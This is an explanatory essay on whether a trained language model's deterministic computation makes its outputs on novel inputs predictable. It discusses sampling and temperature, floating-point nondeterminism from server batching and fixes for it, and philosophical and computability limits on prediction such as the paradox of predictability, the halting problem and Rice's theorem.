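# Does determinism make a trained AI system's behaviour on new inputs predictable?

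## What deterministic, predictable and novel mean here

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Training sets the weights by running the function on many examples and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the results. After training, the developers normally hold the weights fixed, so the network carries out the same calculation whenever anyone uses it. This can easily lead people to believe that somebody, or at least the company that built the system, can know in advance what it will do.

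People do infer predictability from determinism. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. One answered that such a system follows rules, so "given a certain input it should always produce the same output", and expected it to become more predictable with experience. The first part of that answer is about determinism and the second is about the observer's knowledge. People's sense of how well they can predict a system can also be wrong. In a later experiment with 200 users of a program that labels text as positive or negative, Schuff and colleagues made the program's output more random. The users' predictions got worse, but they felt just as able to predict it.

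### How a trained network produces an answer

A trained network can be written as y = f(x; w), where x is the input, w the weights and y the output. The semicolon separates the input, which varies with each use, from the weights, which stay fixed. The function f contains many small computing units, each of which multiplies its incoming numbers by its own weights and passes on a single number. Llama 3.1 405B, a well-known model, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook). Using the model does not change its weights. A model can seem to learn during a conversation, but only its input text has changed, and the effect disappears when the conversation ends.

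For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is a list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next. Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The software puts the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any earlier conversation before the question, cuts the combined text into tokens, and looks up a list of several hundred or more numbers for each token. The network turns these lists into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, say "Charles", adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text, where "Darwin" is now a very likely next token. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

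Randomness can enter this loop when the software picks a token. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, which the network scores at 1.2 (all), 0.9 (the), 0.1 (your) and −0.5 (that). The formula raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same text and the same weights always lead to the same answer. But greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive prose, so most language models use random sampling instead. The software then draws a token according to the probabilities, and in this example it draws "the" about one time in three.

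A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how often the draw picks lower-scoring tokens. The software divides every score by τ before applying the formula, so the probability of token i becomes exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ), where uᵢ is its score. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. As τ approaches zero, the draw turns into greedy decoding, which is therefore also called temperature zero.

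Computers usually make such draws with a pseudo-random generator, an arithmetical procedure that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Training also uses a seed, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are chosen pseudo-randomly. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds generally end with different weights. "Seed" on its own usually means this training seed, and "sampling seed" means the one used for the draws in text generation.

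### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if it gives exactly one output for each complete specification of its input and starting conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* similarly defines a world as deterministic if its state at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The entry also reports the philosopher Jenann Ismael's argument that even a full description of the world needs the clause "and nothing else", in case it omits something that could interfere.

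For a language model, a complete specification covers the weights, the entire input text (including the system prompt), the rule for picking tokens and, where the software samples, the sampling seed. Under that specification, a chatbot that answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday can still be deterministic, setting aside the numerical variation that real services add. If the specification omits the sampling seed, the same chatbot counts as random. If the model can search the web, the search results are also part of its input.

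Predictability, unlike determinism, is defined relative to an observer. A system is predictable when a stated predictor, with stated information and resources, can say the outcome correctly before it happens. The claim "this model is predictable" is therefore incomplete until it specifies who predicts, what they predict, from what information, with what resources, and how far ahead. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI systems as a research field, gives examples that differ widely on these points. The passengers of a self-driving car want to know, before they set out for the mountains in fog, whether it will get them there safely, and they can use the route, the weather and the traffic to predict this. A company wants to know how accurate a language model will be before paying to train it, and has only the planned size of the model, the amount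 of text and the computing budget. A content filter has to predict, a moment beforehand, whether a prompt will draw an unsafe answer.

The target of the prediction matters most for what follows. It may be one exact output, such as the wording of the next answer. It may also be a rate over many inputs, such as the share of a thousand medical questions that a model answers correctly, or an ability of a model that nobody has trained yet. Success at predicting one of these does not guarantee success at predicting another, and often nobody wants to forecast the exact output. For example, the buyer of a machine-written marketing speech hopes for some originality and would be content to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody.

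The resources can go into a formula. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor within a given budget can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all predictors p̂ in the family F_b

Here F_b contains the predictors that fit a budget b of computing power, memory, time or data, v is the actual result, and S is a penalty for the gap between forecast and result, such as the square of that gap. The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One car has trouble on winding roads, and a simple formula with one variable forecasts its trips well. Forecasts for two others require both the windingness of the road and the density of the fog, and for another two no simple formula in those variables works. The six cars are equally predictable in their average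 performance but not on a single trip.

Under this definition, a deterministic system has an unpredictability of zero if the budget allows every computable function, although the paper adds that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. A system that always fails is also as predictable as one that always succeeds, so predictability does not show that a system performs well.

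Determinism and predictability are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A fair die is random, and nobody can predict the next throw with better than a one-in-six chance of being right. But the average of 10,000 throws will lie between 3.45 and 3.55 with a probability above 99 per cent, and this forecast requires knowing only that the die is fair. Randomness does limit how accurately anyone can forecast single cases. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, which still leaves an average squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), however powerful the predictor.

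A good pseudo-random generator is the reverse of the die, because it is fully deterministic yet its output is unpredictable to anyone without the seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that cryptographers use. A generator G stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string. It is secure if no efficient program can distinguish its strings from truly random ones with more than a negligible advantage. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of k. An equivalent condition, from the computer scientist Andrew Yao in 1982, is that no efficient program given the sequence so far can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Someone who has the seed can run G and get every bit right. An observer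 with unlimited computing power can do the same by trying all the seeds. The existence of such generators is a conjecture, but much of modern cryptography relies on it.

Even a much weaker generator can produce output that people cannot trace if they lack information about how it was made. In 2000 the American standards body NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures. It had derived them from 20-byte strings that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. According to the lore, an agency employee had made the strings by scrambling a joke sentence. They actually came from timestamps, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that someone had fed the clock time into drand48, an ordinary generator found on many computers,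 in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a prize for the answer, rewrote the procedure to check it. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, few enough for a computer to try them all, but outsiders had not known which procedure to run. The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable strings as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the choice among them.

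Philosophers have long complained that people confuse determinism with predictability. Karl Popper, for example, defined determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that for humans and other finite agents within the world, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". The philosopher Maar, starting from an analysis by Stephen Kellert, distinguishes four senses of determinism, ranging from a claim about how the world is to a claim about what one can predict. Maar defends the claim about the world but thinks the claim about prediction is probably false.

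### Novel inputs

An input is novel if it was not in the training data, so almost everything people type into a chatbot is novel. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, while a model like Llama is trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber what any training set could hold. The input also includes the rest of the context, so a familiar question under an unfamiliar system prompt is, strictly speaking, novel.

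Most new inputs are unseen examples of a familiar kind. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that was never trained on the question about *The Origin of Species* has probably been trained on one about who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber*. Such inputs come from the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the training examples were drawn. Developers routinely measure performance on them with a test set, a set of examples kept out of training.

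Inputs unlike that population are called "out of distribution". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. A new photograph of a cow in a meadow is novel in the mild sense. If nearly all the cows in the training set stood in meadows, a cow on a beach is novel in the harder sense, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

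There is no agreed test for telling the two apart. Nguyen writes that the field has no universally robust way to tell when an input is out of distribution. This is partly because the training distribution is an idealisation. Developers have a large sample of text or images, but nobody has specified the population it came from. With web-scale text, it is often unclear even whether a test question was in the training data, so the mild sense of "novel" can be hard to verify too.

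### The argument from determinism to predictability

Using these definitions, we can write out in full the argument from "the same calculation every time". The first four statements are the premises, and the fifth is the conclusion.

1. A trained system gives one output for each input.
2. What is determined can in principle be known in advance.
3. The system's makers have the information and the means to work it out.
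4. The training data they chose settle what the system does.
5. So the system's behaviour on novel inputs is predictable.

Each premise has some support. Premise 1 describes the function f(x; w) with w held fixed. Premise 2 goes back to Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present. Premise 3 is plausible because software can be known more exactly than the rest of nature. A physicist's equations only approximate a storm or a star, but a neural network, as Nguyen observes, consists entirely of mathematics and code, and its developers have the exact value of every weight. Premise 4 is plausible because the system learned from examples its makers picked, so one would expect it to treat a new case as it treats the most similar old ones.

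The premises give two arguments for the conclusion. The first, in premises 1 to 3, is that the makers have the function and can therefore calculate its value for any input. The second, in premise 4, is that someone who knows what the system learned from could tell how it will behave without doing the calculation. The arguments are largely independent, so an objection to one may not affect the other.

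The conclusion also leaves some of the five blanks open. Premise 3 fills in the predictor (the makers), their information (the weights and the data) and their resources (whatever computers they own), but the argument leaves out what exactly they can predict and how far ahead. Predicting the exact wording of an answer to a question nobody has yet asked is much harder than predicting the share of correct answers to a thousand such questions. A forecast of what next year's model will be able to do is not about a fixed function, since that model's weights do not exist yet.

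## Whether deployed models are deterministic in practice

Premise 1 of the argument is that a trained system gives one output for each input. The companies that sell access to language models do not promise this. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Advanced usage*, outputs are "non-deterministic by default", and fixing the sampling seed makes them "(mostly) deterministic". According to Anthropic's reference page *Method*, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. Random sampling explains why a chatbot's answers normally vary, but decoding at temperature zero is greedy and involves no random draw. The weights are also the same every time, so the remaining variation comes from the arithmetic, not from differences between training runs.

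### How the same question gets different answers

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The exact sum in the brackets has 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the computer drops the 0.1 and stores 1e20. Subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. In 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20), the large numbers cancel first and the answer is 0.1. Horace He also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random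 orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models commonly use a much coarser format, BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change the result. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, which has twice as many bits, both orders give the same result.

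A network performs such sums constantly, because each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights and adds up the products, often thousands of them. The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Small programs called kernels divide the sums among the many cores of the server's graphics processors (GPUs). A large batch provides enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software often splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the subtotals at the end. The sequence of roundings applied to one user's numbers therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on repeatable text generation, attributes the variation to this combination of rounding and changing batches.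 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source.

The resulting errors are small, although they can grow as they pass through the network's layers. They change the output of greedy decoding only when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million points in generated text. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the second. But at about one point in a hundred the gap was below 0.1, so the top token was at most 10 per cent more probable. In BF16,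 moving the calculation to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.06, enough to reverse some of these near-ties. Yuan and colleagues show one such reversal. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

Changing only the batch has the same effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the next tokens a small model chose when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The chosen token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19 per cent. All 62 were among the 4.3 per cent of choices where the gap was below 0.05. If each token in a 1,000-token answer had a 0.19 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others, the answer would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one change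 (1 − 0.9981¹⁰⁰⁰).

One changed token can change the rest of the answer, because it becomes part of the input for every later token. Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The texts diverged further at later points where the model rated two tokens almost equally likely.

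### A deterministic server with varying answers

Some GPU programs add up the cores' results as they arrive, in an unpredictable order. Many engineers had blamed this for the variation in models' answers, but He argues that the programs that generate text almost never work this way. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will normally return exactly the same answers.

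The results of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty support this. When they ran each text alone a second time, no tokens changed. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. They therefore describe the effect as a small set of alternative arithmetic paths rather than random noise. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of how language models store earlier text, reports one exception. Repeating a calculation on one type of Nvidia hardware reproduced the same bits at only 30 per cent of positions. The researchers traced the problem to a single kernel, and switching it off made the repeats identical.

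The server can be deterministic while each of its users sees variation, because the users do not know the whole input. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write this as a formula. Leaving out a term for the settings of their own system, it is:

y = F(x, s; M, D; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the sampling seed, M the model with its weights, D the deployment (the hardware and software that run the model), and B the state of the batch, including other people's requests. A user controls x and sometimes s. The company controls M and D, and B depends on who else is online. The function f(x; w) from the first section omits B because other requests would make no difference in exact arithmetic. But the hardware computes a rounded version of f, and the rounding depends on B and D.

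So premise 1 is true of the mathematical function and, in most cases, of the server as a whole, but it is false of the service a user sees if "input" means what the user typed. Even when the batch has no effect, the model may receive input that users do not notice. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for the Llama 3.2 model inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made up to 37.6 per cent of the answers to the same questions differ between GPUs.

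Limited testing can also make a system look deterministic when it is not. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores did not depend on the batch when each text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, however, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two best scores at more than half of the positions, which a test of only the longer texts would have missed. Repeating a test a few times is also weak evidence. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), which tested commercial models on regulatory documents, notes that five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45 per cent per run.

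### How much the answers vary

The effect on results can be large, especially for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using greedy decoding, under 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answer to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Part of the spread in accuracy arises because the test is small, so each problem counts for 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. The two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points in accuracy on AIME, and by about 100 to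 200 tokens in length.

On shorter and easier problems, the wording varies much more than the result. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a study of AI-written programs, reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 6 to 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero. Every version was correct, and they differed only in details such as variable names and comments. In these experiments, a forecast of the success rate would have been nearly right even though a forecast of the exact text would often have failed.

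Outsiders can no longer run this kind of test on many of the leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes of May 2026, trying to change the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 returns an error. The researchers who tested models on medical device documents got the same error when they requested temperature zero from two OpenAI models of the GPT-6 family and two Claude 5.5 models. Google's Gemini models accepted the setting but did not apply it. Users of these models cannot request greedy decoding, so they get random sampling on top of any numerical variation. Where OpenAI lets users fix the seed, it also returns a code that identifies the state of its systems, which may change a few times a year. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, there is still a small chance of a different answer even when the seed, the settings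 and this code all match.

### Making answers repeatable

Engineers can remove the numerical variation by making the system batch-invariant, which means that the output for one request does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Horace He did this by rewriting the kernels to add up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. For example, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored items into four equal pieces because four cores were free. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, so it divides the same items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Richard Feynman were identical.

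The repair made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. SGLang and vLLM, another program for running language models, have since added repeatable modes. Operators have to switch on the one in vLLM, according to its *batch invariance* documentation. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Their own system, Detent, reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times by keeping the fast kernels and fixing only the few values through which the batch influences the choice among them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels in both training and running a leading open model, and reports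 minimal overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The order of addition can change with batch size, but also when a server processes a long prompt in several pieces or reuses stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang under these conditions. Most configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them produced mismatches in every category with Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then built their own engine, with computer-checked proofs that neither the scheduling of requests nor the reuse of stored calculations can change a request's scores, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

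Different hardware is harder to deal with, because each generation of GPUs uses different kernels and rounds numbers in its own undocumented way. Cooper and colleagues compared three generations of Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. With ordinary BF16 software, the output text differed on at least one GPU for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test. Higher precision reduces such differences. Yuan and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of one model's answers on MATH500 diverged across their set-ups in BF16, against 2.2 per cent in FP32. Cooper and colleagues explain that no level of precision eliminates the differences, because near-ties occur at every scale. Making the errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

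Their system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition instead. It covers the linear layers, which multiply by the weights and do most of the arithmetic, and uses only operations whose results a published standard specifies to the last bit. The output of these layers was identical on all three GPUs in every test. Whole answers matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the response to one problem out of more than a thousand differed because of a single tied token, though the final answer was the same on all three GPUs. ReproFuse had left attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to each other, unchanged, and the H100's attention kernel caused the difference.

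Premise 1 therefore fails for many services as companies now run them, but the companies choose to run them this way for reasons of speed and cost. An operator can get one output for each input, at least on fixed hardware and software. With Detent, this took 4 to 17 per cent more time per token. Numerical noise alone is a weak objection to the argument from determinism, since the argument's defenders can reply that they mean a system with the noise removed.

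### Repeatability and foresight

These fixes make a model's answers repeatable. If a bank's model turned down a loan application, an auditor with the same model, software and hardware could run the same input again and get exactly the same text. A customer could use the same method to check that a provider ran the model it advertised. Repeatability also helps developers find faults and train models, because they can tell a real change in behaviour from a rounding difference.

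A model can be deterministic without anyone knowing its output beforehand. Qin and colleagues call text generation deterministic if two runs with the same configuration, prompt and starting state of the token-picking procedure always produce the same scores and tokens, for as many steps as both have completed. The definition doesn't restrict what those tokens are, and they point out that a system could satisfy it while giving wrong outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's repaired server gave the same account of Feynman 1,000 times, but Horace He learned what that account was by running the model.

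Repeatability helps with prediction when the same prompt has been run before. If a developer tests a prompt before release and nothing in the input or the deployment changes, the repaired system will give the same answer afterwards. The unrepaired server allows a weaker forecast. Anyone who had read its first hundred answers about Feynman could have predicted "Queens" for the next one and been right about 99 times in 100. A novel input has no earlier runs to rely on, so somebody has to run the model on it or find another way to work out the answer.

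## Whether everything determined can be known in advance

Premise 2 is that what is determined can in principle be known in advance. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of this idea in 1814, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single moment. If it could also analyse all these data, it would know both the past and the future with certainty. Laplace thought the astronomy of his time gave a faint idea of such an intelligence.

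The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against equating determinism with predictability. It suggests that Laplace probably had God in mind, because no intelligence inside the world, even an infinite one, could have enough computing power to predict the future of a world like ours. But even with unlimited computing power, a predictor inside the world would fail to predict the behaviour of some very simple machines.

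### The paradox of predictability

*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a box with a red and a green light bulb and a red and a green button. Pressing either button lights the bulb of the other colour after a set delay. A predictor who knows the wiring, the laws of physics and everything else must forecast which bulb will light up and announce the forecast by pressing the button of that colour. The forecast will always be wrong. The box has no free will and involves no randomness, and anyone could build one.

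Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. They debated it in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly in connection with free will, and then largely forgot it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) revived it in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* and reduced it to a few lines of algebra. At time t₁ a predictor makes a prediction P, which is either 0 or 1. At a later time t₂ a device performs an action A, also 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if P = A. But the device receives the prediction and always does the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution.

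Everything in this example is still determined. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, then P will be 0 and the action A will be 1. Anyone who knows the arrangement can work this out beforehand. The predictor can too, but it cannot write 1, because doing so would change the action to 0.

Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees external prediction, by an observer outside the universe, but not embedded prediction, by a part of the same universe. They show the difference by counting equations. If U₀ is the state of the universe at the start, the laws of nature fix both the prediction and the action:

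P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

An external observer makes a separate prediction P\*, which only has to satisfy P\* = A. Since P\* is not an event in the universe, nothing else constrains it, and the observer can always choose the right value. An embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A, but the first two equations already fix both P and A, so whether they match depends on the details of the situation.

Knowing more about the device does not help the embedded predictor, because P = not-P has no solution. Extra speed does not help either. The predictor might work out that the device will respond to a forecast of 0 with 1, and change its forecast to 1, but the device will then switch to 0, and so on. A much faster predictor could succeed by waiting until the device had no time left to react, but Rummens and Cuypers object that this would hardly be a prediction, so they require the forecast at a definite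 time before the action. The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). For any predicting device, there is some question about its own universe that it cannot answer correctly. This holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states and the device can compute things that no ordinary computer can.

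Most forecasts avoid the problem because they hardly affect what they are about. The gravitational pull of an astronomer's calculations on Jupiter, for example, is far too small to matter. Even a forecast that does affect the outcome can be correct. If the action depends on the prediction through some function, A = f(P), the predictor needs a value for which P = f(P). A "fatalist" device that always does what the forecast says makes every forecast true. If publishing a turnout forecast of P per cent leads to an actual turnout of 30 + P/2 per cent, a forecast of 60 per cent will come true. Rummens and Cuypers think that such solutions are exceptional, but the turnout example shows that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the forecast's own effect.

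### Rival explanations

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. The laws and a set of past events fix a future event only if nothing else affects it, and a predictor inside the universe can never establish that condition, however much it learns about the past. Relativity gives a physical reason for this limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so some influences on an event tomorrow cannot yet have reached anyone trying to predict it today.

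This limits Laplace's intelligence, but a predictor does not need to know about distant galaxies to tell what the box with crossed wires will do. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, raises a similar objection to the idea that embedded predictors fail because they cannot measure the world with infinite precision. For example, a device can be built to turn on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, so that small measurement errors make no difference. Missing information matters even less for a language model, because its complete specification is a finite list of numbers that its makers can store.

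Ismael's second point applies better to the box. The forecast is one of the causes of the event, so the predictor has to predict its own prediction first, then revise that prediction to account for the result. Ismael calls this interference and finds it mostly in social life. Publishing an election forecast affects who turns out to vote, and investors act on each other's predictions, but guesses about the Oscars have little effect on who wins.

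Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that we can accept the possibility of a perfect predictor, because the story merely combines claims that cannot all be true. They compare it to someone who claims to predict correctly that you will eat eggs tomorrow, and adds that hearing this will make you choose something else. The logician Kurt Gödel took a similar view, according to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*. He thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned of it could act to negate it. He concluded that the theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it.

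Syrakos argues that the paradox shows nothing about whether deterministic systems are predictable, and illustrates this with a row of falling dominoes. A heavy block can go into one of two slots near the last domino. In the first slot it props the domino up, and in the second it lets the domino fall. The predictor must use the first slot to announce that the domino will fall, and the second to announce that it will stand. Without the talk of prediction, the task is to make a domino fall while propping it up, or stand while leaving it unsupported, which nobody could do however much they knew.

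Syrakos is right that the future of the box or the dominoes is not hidden from anyone. The predictor fails only because it has to announce its forecast in a way that makes the forecast false. But premise 2 still needs an exception for forecasts that reach the system they are about, because a predictor inside the world cannot always keep its forecasts from doing so.

### The halting problem

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to a result in computer science that the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. The halting problem is to tell, for any given program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case.

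The proof starts by supposing that such a program, H, exists. We could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is that p would stop, and stopping if the prediction is that p would run forever. When D receives its own text, the prediction is about what D itself will do with that input, and D does the opposite. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

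D does the opposite of what H answers, just as the box with crossed wires does the opposite of what the pressed button indicates. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) describes the conclusion Gijsbers draws from this similarity. According to Gijsbers, an observer outside the universe still has to work out a forecast from the initial state and the laws. If a device inside the universe can carry out the same reasoning, it can do the opposite of the result even if nobody reveals the forecast to it. On this view, an observer's forecast can be wrong even when it is made from outside the universe, and even perfect knowledge of deterministic laws does not make everything predictable.

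Rummens has replied that the paradox also arises when everything is decidable. The predictor that writes 0 by default is an example, since everyone can work out that the device will answer with 1. He accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct, but thinks it relies on artificial conditions and has little bearing on how people interact.

Takács sides with Gijsbers in arguing that no physical agent can predict its own decisions. Learning the prediction changes the agent's brain, so the calculation is out of date as soon as it is finished. But a change in the brain need not change the decision. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, someone who learns of a prediction that they will help a neighbour mend a shed may still help. Syrakos gives a stronger argument, that a computer cannot predict itself in full detail because it would have to store all the future contents of its memory in that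 same memory.

The halting problem also differs from the paradox in having no time limit. Syrakos notes that we can always find out a program's state after a trillion steps by running it for that long. But we may be unable to find out whether it will ever do a particular thing. Suppose an immortal person were a deterministic machine, and we simulated their future to learn whether they would ever say "abibliophobia". If they said it in year 1001, the simulation would eventually show this, but if they never said it, we might run the simulation forever without getting an answer.

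### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to almost everything else they might do. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. Every such property is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to AI safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

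The proof shows that a procedure for checking behaviour would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever prints an insult. To find out whether a program p stops on input x, we write a new program that runs p on x without printing its output, then prints an insult. The new program prints the insult only if p stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether p stops, which Turing proved no program can do in general. The same method works for any other property that the theorem covers.

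Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but many individual cases are still easy. For example, the program "print 2 and stop" will clearly stop and will not print an insult. Programmers can also write software in a restricted style that makes it easy to check.

### Where trained systems fall

One pass through a neural network ends after a known number of steps, because the network has a fixed number of units and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. For the model with 405 billion weights described earlier, producing one token takes roughly 800 billion multiplications and additions, plus the arithmetic for relating the tokens to each other. If the operator limits answers to 1,000 tokens, the model makes at most 1,000 passes, so the halting problem does not arise. Anyone with the weights, the input and enough computing power can find the answer by doing the same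 arithmetic.

Questions about all possible inputs are also decidable if the inputs have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many inputs. Even a model that can write without limit is a finite system if it uses greedy decoding and reads only the last N tokens of the text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, at most V^N different texts can fill this window. Once the window is full, the model must either stop or return to an earlier window text within V^N steps, and if it returns to one, it repeats itself forever. Running the model for that long would therefore show whether it ever writes a particular word. This would take impractically long for any real model, but the question is still computable.

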